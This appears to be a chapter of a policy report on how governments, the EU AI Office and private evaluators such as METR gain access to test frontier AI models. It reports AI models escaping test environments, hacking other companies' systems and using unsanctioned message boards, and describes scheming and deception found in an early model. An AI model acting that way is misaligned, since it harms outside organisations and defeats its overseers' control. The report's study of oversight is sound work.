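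Some critics of the way the administration runs the scheme support the testing itself. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses, and that advanced hacking models belong among them. It objects to the procedure, arguing that a company can plan around published thresholds and fixed time limits, but has to rely on its relationship with officials if they decide each case at their discretion. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who also support voluntary review, concede that a secret benchmark combined with government influence over the partner list lets officials favor some companies over others.

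### The framework of August 2026

The officials had until 1 August to finish the framework. In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft and sent in edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited the White House in the same period to discuss the tests and his company's coming models, according to Rozen's Reuters report, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). On 3 August an official said the framework had been ready by the deadline but declined to give details of the metrics or how agencies would report results.

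The next day, White House staff went through the framework with the industry. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies involved, and Axios reported that Nvidia staff took part. Accounts differ on how much the companies already knew. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Three of them may have commented on a draft in July without seeing the final version. The White House decided not to publish the framework, even though it isn't classified, so companies that weren't invited learned nothing officially.

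Most of what outsiders know about the framework's scope comes from unnamed people briefed by officials or companies. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order's definition instead depends on a measured level of hacking ability. Officials might use the broad description to decide which developers to approach and the classified benchmark to decide whether each model is covered, but nobody in government has confirmed this.

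The term "closed-source" excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told developers about this exclusion the same day Cairncross, the official in the headline, publicly promoted American open-source AI. The exclusion fits that policy and spares small developers a review they might struggle to afford. But it is an odd security measure, because testing before release matters most for models that a developer can't recall. A company could also avoid review by publishing a dangerous model's weights, although it would be giving away a very expensive product.

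Axios' sources say that companies with less advanced models will probably be left out too. That may suit some of them, but critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) suspect that the US government is quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. This makes the released model less likely to differ from the one tested, but it gives the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

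Little is known about how the government has used the framework since. In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". That goes well beyond the order, which concerns only models above a threshold. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the agency was holding extensive discussions with leading developers, but Kosiba didn't name any that had joined. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, reported the same on 13 October. It was still unclear then which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

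### Biological risks and loss of control

Under the order, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into networks would fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in American policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

Biological and chemical weapons come under the Commerce Department's agreements instead. The Guardian's *US and Tech Firms Strike Deal to Review AI Models* (2026) lists both among the risks that the department's testing centre would check for in models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. So the well-resourced NSA leads on hacking, while biological testing depends on CAISI and its small budget. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the most capable models tend to be good at many things, and a hacking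 threshold may catch some that are also dangerous in biology. Once agencies have such a model, the order doesn't forbid them to test it for other risks, although the terms agreed with the developer might. The framework's reported definition refers generally to national security risks, so it would also allow this.

Loss of control is harder to cover in such a test, because it depends both on what a model can do and on what it does without being asked. A hacking benchmark could have measured the skill of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July, but it would not have shown that they would use that skill against a real company. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Rozen. Protect Democracy complains that researchers working on loss of control cannot find out whether the government's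 framework tests for it.

Government access may also come too late to address this risk. It begins at most 30 days before the trusted partners receive a model, and the OpenAI models escaped during internal testing.

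## The European Union's legal power to demand access

AISI and the American agencies need a developer's consent to test a model, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses it access. The power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to any company offering a model in the European Union, wherever it is based.

The Act calls developers "providers" and sets special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is normal for a frontier model. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

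### From a warning to an evaluation

The process can start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, lets the panel send the office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the developer. A simple majority of the panel must approve it, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a guide to the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission can then choose whether to use its powers.

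An alert can also reveal a model that its developer never declared. The Commission can classify such a model as a systemic risk on its own authority, under the passage in the Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*.

Under Article 91, the Commission can also start by demanding the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check their compliance. As activeMind.legal's *Article 91* shows, the scientific panel can ask the Commission to send such a request when the panel needs the information for its own work. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline. Before sending a request, the AI Office may talk to the developer in what the Act calls a structured dialogue.

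Access to the model itself comes under Article 92. The AI Office first has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* then gives two grounds for an evaluation:

- The office wants to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- The office wants to investigate EU-wide risks from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel.

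The AI Office could decide by itself to investigate a frontier model, without an alert from the panel and without sending questions first. The words "in particular" in the AI Act make an alert the typical reason for an investigation but not a condition of one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power more narrowly, as available when information falls short or the panel issues an alert.

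The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before making the request, the office can hold another structured dialogue, this time about the developer's own tests and safeguards.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently failing to give access. The 3% limit is the higher one for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer. The Commission must let the developer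 respond before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

These fines are large, but they work only on a company that wants to keep doing business in Europe. EU officials cannot take a model from a data centre in Texas, so a developer that would rather pay the fine or give up its European customers could still refuse them access.

### What the developer has to hand over

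Article 92 allows access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send prompts to a model and receive its answers, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It took effect on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the power to demand access began.

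Under the regulation, the Commission may ask for far more access than a customer account gives. It may ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission must specify in each decision what access it wants, and that access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, a test of how easily users can get round the filters might need only an API.

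Under the regulation, the Commission can also set minimum speeds and capacities for access, and the developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. Otherwise, a developer could grant access but allow only ten prompts an hour, which is of little use to an evaluator that has to run a test thousands of times. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer cannot study the tests as they run.

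The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or through ordinary procurement, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When assessing an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but it could complicate the appointment of experienced private evaluators, many of whom gained their experience by testing models for developers. The developer can submit a reasoned objection to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

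### Models that are not on the European market

Article 92 refers only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". It does not state that the Commission "can evaluate models before release", although Stan (2026) reported this in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when the powers took effect. No part of the Act requires a developer to submit a model for official testing before launch. Whether the AI Office could still demand an unreleased model depends on definitions elsewhere in the Act, which lawyers interpret differently.

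The narrow reading starts with the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* shows beside the text. This definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The definition of a provider, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, likewise covers someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes from these definitions that the duties to document, evaluate and secure a model depend on its reaching the market. The commentary calls this a structural gap, because the Act regulates finished models while the incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing. Article 2(8) also supports the narrow reading, because it excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before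 the model is on the market or in service.

The wider reading relies on duties that begin before a model's release. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the main condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will meet the condition, and the notice may arrive months before launch. Under the Act's preamble, developers should also evaluate these models before first placing them on the market. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run. It would be odd to impose these duties if the Act did not apply to a model until its release.

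These duties give the AI Office information, but Article 92 governs access separately. Once a developer notifies the office that a powerful model is coming, the office can start asking about it, but the notice doesn't entitle the office to the model itself. Lawmakers may have wanted developers to prepare before launch without letting officials into every laboratory.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model also counts as being on the market if the developer builds it into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exception, so a frontier developer can't avoid the rule simply by saying that its model is for internal use.

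Location still matters because the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the Union. If engineers in a developer's Dublin office use an unreleased model to write code every day, the AI Office has a reasonable argument that the model is in service there. The argument is much weaker if only staff in San Francisco use the model, and weaker still if only its testers do.

A model can also be on sale elsewhere but legally unreleased in Europe. Anthropic at first supplied Claude Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so in early September it probably wasn't on the EU market even though customers were using it. Supplying it to a single European bank, even free of charge, might have placed it on that market.

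The July regulation offers some support for the Commission acting before a model is released. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the developer appears to have broken the Act. This seems to imply that a developer can break the Act before release. But the wording would also fit a model already on sale whose further supply the Commission wants to stop, and implementing rules cannot give the Commission powers that the Act withholds.

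Stan's summary therefore goes further than the text supports. The AI Office can clearly demand access to a systemic-risk model that is on the European market, and it can plausibly argue for access to one that a company already uses in its European offices. For a model still in testing, the narrow reading fits the wording better, because Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point, and it would probably rule on it only if a developer refused access and contested the fine.

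### External testing under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside testing more directly than the Act, which leaves doubt on the point. The Commission published the code in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by some other means.

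Developers that sign the safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

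Under the code, evaluators should also get adequate access, information and time, and the developer may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without their permission. Evaluators need subject expertise, sound information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. After release, signatories continue to give some independent evaluators free access to help find risks that the earlier tests missed.

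Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluators. The AI Office normally receives a report on the model and its risks by launch, though in some circumstances it can arrive up to 15 business days later. The report should include any available findings from outside evaluators, or explain why there were none. The code can therefore lead to independent testing before release, but it doesn't give the AI Office itself access to test the model during that period.

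The code also requires each company to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks its systemic risks, and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for doing so. Assigning these roles helps enforcement because officials need someone inside the company who can explain why nobody outside it tested a model.

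The Commission can fine a signatory that breaks the code only if it finds a breach of the Act. Under Article 101, it must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets the amount.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office probably first used its powers on 24 August, though reports give different dates. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to that day. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and saw the process from their side. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Two other reports give later dates, which seem to mark public confirmations of the requests. Huxiu reports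 that Virkkunen confirmed them on 29 August, and TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them on 1 September.

According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It sent questions about dangerous models to some developers of the "most advanced" models, although some accounts give the impression that all of the companies had to answer them. Virkkunen didn't name the developers, and said the Commission had left out others because it had already been in close contact with them.

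The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked how much access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. The answers should give the office an unusually good view of private testing, because it can compare companies' arrangements and fine any company that misleads it.

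The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Euractiv explains that if a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the developer risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 101 doesn't mention a second request, so the Commission may have chosen to add this step.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the summer's attacks

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their models. In opening remarks to the scientific panel the same day, Virkkunen said the office's questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

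Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The switch to formal requests matters legally because the office can evaluate a model for compliance only after finding the information it requested under *Article 91* insufficient, and documents that a company volunteered don't count. If the formal answers also fall short, the office can request access to the model.

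According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

This case could test the limits of the Act. Lawyers told the press in October that the research exemption puts both incidents outside the Act because they happened during testing. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg story, reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans suggest the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission could then argue that a company with models on the European market had a faulty risk management system, and use the escape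 as evidence, without having to treat the escaped model as a product.

The exemption may not cover every model involved. Stan identifies one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face as Sol, which OpenAI launched widely on 8 July. If the version that escaped was essentially the one on sale, it would be hard to describe as still in development. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. The notification may have been a precaution, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to accepting that the Act applied.

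Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission might open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no proceedings against either company and no evaluation of any model under Article 92. It can ask for access without opening proceedings, so an evaluation could come first.

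### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The evaluation unit's 36 staff could probably examine one model thoroughly, but not every new frontier model. AISI, which is far larger, took almost three years to test its first 30 or so models. An evaluation under Article 92 also requires work that AISI can avoid. The AI Office has to consult the Board, specify the access it wants and justify each step well enough to defend it in court, possibly against a developer with far more lawyers.

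The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would advise the office on model testing. The panel's 60 experts and outside contractors can also carry out evaluations. But the office's own staff still have to choose the tests, supervise the experts and interpret the results. They will also have to read replies about copyright from more than 30 companies, although other units may take on much of that work.

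The process is also slow. More than three months after the first requests, the office was still at the question-and-answer stage. Over a similar period in the autumn, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released several models. An evaluation that begins with written questions and proceeds at this pace would usually finish some time after the model went on sale, perhaps after a newer one had replaced it. It could still establish whether the developer broke the law, and its findings might apply to the next model, but it would be of little use for deciding whether to release the model it evaluated.

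Some campaigners want the office to move faster and rely less on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups pointed out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results, and to follow requests for information with evaluations.

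## How private evaluators and auditors get in

A private evaluator such as METR needs the developer's permission to test a model, and the developer largely sets the terms. The evaluator can't demand a model, as the AI Office can, and has no minister to lobby the White House for one. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to use outside testers, but they choose the testers themselves.

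### What an evaluator agrees to

Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator have to agree which models the evaluator will see, which questions it will try to answer, how long it has and what it must keep confidential. These agreements are usually private, but the main terms of one became public in August 2026. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and METR worked with Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. They were investigating an incident rather than testing a model before launch, but they needed the same kind of permission.

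Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research explains that the agreement covered only how the AI agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the attack. Almost all the data came from the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had disclosed at Black Hat, a security conference, that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. It had also disclosed that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Both matters were out of scope, so the investigators could not say whether anyone at OpenAI should have noticed the message boards two months earlier.

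Readers can see these gaps because OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and general terms of their work. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI kept the right to redact other non-public information. An evaluator that accepts a narrow scope without getting permission to disclose it risks misleading the public, even if everything in its report is true.

Evaluators can ask for much more access than customers get. In July, a month before the Hugging Face report, METR listed the questions that outside investigators of such incidents should answer and the access they might need. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to let it test models in use inside the companies and read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also let METR review unpublished evidence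 on the risk of their own AI agents intentionally causing harm. Each company received a private report and had a say in how METR used its non-public evidence.

An older METR post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, describes informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and states that METR did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. METR has since had far deeper access to four of the largest developers, but all four chose to take part, and a company with more to hide could have declined.

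Apollo Research also tests unreleased models at developers' invitation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025 to report its tests and safeguards, describes Apollo's tests of an early version. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Apollo's advice was useful because it had early access, but Anthropic was not required to follow it.

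### Who pays

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge for. AISI is among its funders, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on assessing loss of control. METR now also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it would accept money from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding.

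METR raised around $71 million in donor commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is about seven times the annual budget of the US Commerce Department's testing centre, though the donations may arrive over several years.

Commercial firms charge for their work. Schellman, an American company that assesses clients' cybersecurity and other technology, also sells accredited AI assurance services. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many existing evaluations focus on performance and don't measure, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

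Because METR is funded by donations, it can turn down a job whose terms it dislikes more easily than a firm that depends on fees and has to think about the next contract. But fees can pay for routine work at many companies every year, which few donors would want to fund. METR's model suits a small number of difficult investigations and would be hard to extend to a yearly check of every developer.

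### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks whether the company does what it has promised or what a standard requires. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

Suppose a developer promises that nobody can copy a model's weights without approval from two colleagues. An evaluator could test the model for a month without learning whether this is true. An auditor would read the access logs, interview staff and perhaps ask an engineer to try copying the weights without approval. The auditor might also confirm that the developer ran every hacking test it promised, but be unable to judge whether the tests were any good.

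METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything". Its recent work is closer to an audit because METR now reviews companies' internal evidence as well as their models. But it still chooses many of its own questions, whereas an auditor starts from a set of requirements.

Financial auditors check companies against detailed, public requirements, and an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors of listed companies. AI companies have mostly written their own safety commitments, so two auditors could apply different ideas of what "adequate" means to the same developer and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

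### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The White House now lists xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

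1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
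4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The third layer blurs the distinction between evaluating and auditing. It is meant to assess a company's controls, which is an auditor's job. But a company could hire an evaluator to attack its safeguards and reasonably argue that this tested its controls. The company would then have met the layer's wording without letting anyone look at how it trains models or who can access the weights.

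The accord creates no new regulatory duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters the accord was "a start".

The accord had no deadlines at first. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December its leaders met the six companies to set dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan to put technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committees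 is softer. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies "will aim" to convene them by the same January date to review compliance.

The companies therefore had four weeks to hire auditors. A company that already works with an outside assessor could do that easily, but one starting from nothing might have to take whoever is available. The hiring deadline also falls awkwardly, a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, and the board committee may meet to review compliance before the auditor has examined anything. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

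A company that hires its auditor before finalising a standard can improve the draft if the auditor objects that it is too vague to check. But an auditor who helps to write a standard is then poorly placed to criticise it.

The White House statement of 3 December also describes the job differently from the accord. The companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds like continuous work on the models themselves. Under the accord's September text, the outsider assesses the company's controls. The two jobs need different staff and different access. Unless the task force settles which job the auditor is to do, six companies could each hire an "external auditor" and get six services that nobody can compare.

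### Choosing the auditors

Even before the accord, organisations were competing to become the trusted outside examiner. Curi reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups, including METR, too close to the leading developers. The administration wanted the industry to find its own solution. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser suggested calling in John Carmack, a video game programmer.

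Commercial auditors want rules about who may conduct audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the lack of oversight of auditors as a giant loophole in the accord. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Schellman and A-LIGN would probably profit from accreditation rules that kept out cheaper competitors. Their concern is still reasonable, because a company required only to hire "an auditor" can choose a lenient one.

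A more ambitious answer is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to jobs, funded by fees from companies that opted in. Auditors would then have less reason to please a developer in the hope of a second contract. AISI also tests models and publishes results, so the memo overstates the problem when it describes safety claims as resting entirely on companies' own tests and on assessors they select. The companies most in need of an audit could also decline to opt in. The proposal depends on Congress, where the House speaker described agreement on AI legislation in September as "elusive".

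Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Frontier developers would fund it and could volunteer models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Taylor, who helped found the American government's testing centre and now runs an AI company, would rather have that centre publish evaluations and place its testers alongside developers' engineers. Hassabis's scheme could start sooner because it doesn't need public money, but developers could withhold the models that most needed testing.

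### California and New York

State laws support outside assessment mainly by making companies disclose it. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using over 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much third-party evaluators were involved.

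SB 53 doesn't require a developer to have any particular model tested or audited by an outsider. A company that used no outside evaluators could still release the model, but would have to disclose that it used none, which might embarrass it. However, a developer must follow its own published framework, so one that commits to outside testing in its framework and then skips it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to do the testing they promise, but also a reason to keep their promises vague.

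California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a stronger rule by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, relies on published frameworks and does not require an independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The six companies in the accord have voluntarily promised to hire an auditor, which goes further than either law requires, but neither state can enforce that promise unless the company writes it into its framework.

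### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company needs employees who will explain what the logs mean, which experiment went wrong and where to look next. In autumn 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can do this.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October, the press was reporting that an internal investigation had found they mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). A week later, both sides gave public accounts.

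OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information or the breach in more detail.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was dismissed because of the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' behaviour open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the researchers said Balesni had taken care to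 remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could have asked Korbak to talk to METR and still have had rules about which documents to share and through which channel. If those rules were clear and Korbak broke them, the company had a legitimate complaint, since no developer will let evaluators in if its staff can hand them anything. But if the rules were unclear, or OpenAI applied them more strictly because METR's findings were unwelcome, the dismissals punished the cooperation that the company had promised. Deciding between these versions would require both the messages and the rules that applied to them, and neither side had published both by the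 time of Chan's report.

Whoever is right, other employees have reason to be cautious. An engineer who hears that a colleague lost his job over the way he talked to METR may answer the next evaluator's questions narrowly, or consult a lawyer before answering. A contract can reduce the problem by naming the employees who may speak to the evaluator, listing what they may share and promising that the company won't punish them for answering within those limits.

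SB 53 protects employees responsible for critical safety risks when they report serious dangers or violations to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to private evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would have to rely on the company's policies or another law for protection.

### Testing without permission

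An ordinary account is enough to test a public model, but developers' terms of service generally forbid bypassing safeguards, which is what a safeguard tester tries to do. The developer can close the tester's account and, in principle, sue for breach of contract. For a small research group, losing the account mid-study may be the more realistic risk.

Computer misuse law adds a less likely but more serious risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the law by ruling that people do not "exceed authorized access" merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. This makes it harder to treat every breach of a website's terms as a crime. It is less clear how the law applies to someone who tricks a model into revealing data that their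 account was never meant to reach. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also prohibits unauthorised access, and Parliament passed it without a specific defence for researchers.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That helps a tester looking for a flaw that exposes users' data, but it may not cover one checking whether a model gives advice on biological weapons, because such advice isn't obviously a computer security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

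Even an invited evaluator faces some legal risk, because a developer can authorise access only to its own systems. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. If this happened during an outside evaluator's test, the affected organisation could take legal action against the evaluator, whatever the developer had agreed. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action under California's computer fraud law over the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator would be wise to ask the developer to cover such claims in the contract, and to agree beforehand who is responsible for containing the model.

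The best-known proposal for protecting uninvited testers is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The paper asks developers to make two commitments. The first is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The second, a technical commitment, is not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, and an independent body could approve researchers in advance or hear appeals.

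Companies worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. The proposal partly addresses this by making protection depend on conduct, so anyone who stole data or published a working attack before the developer could fix the flaw would lose it. A company can withdraw a voluntary safe harbour, but Congress or a state legislature could provide firmer protection by writing a research defence into law. Neither would help researchers test an unreleased model, because even if they were safe from lawsuits, they would still have no account through which to reach it.

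## How much of the model the evaluator receives

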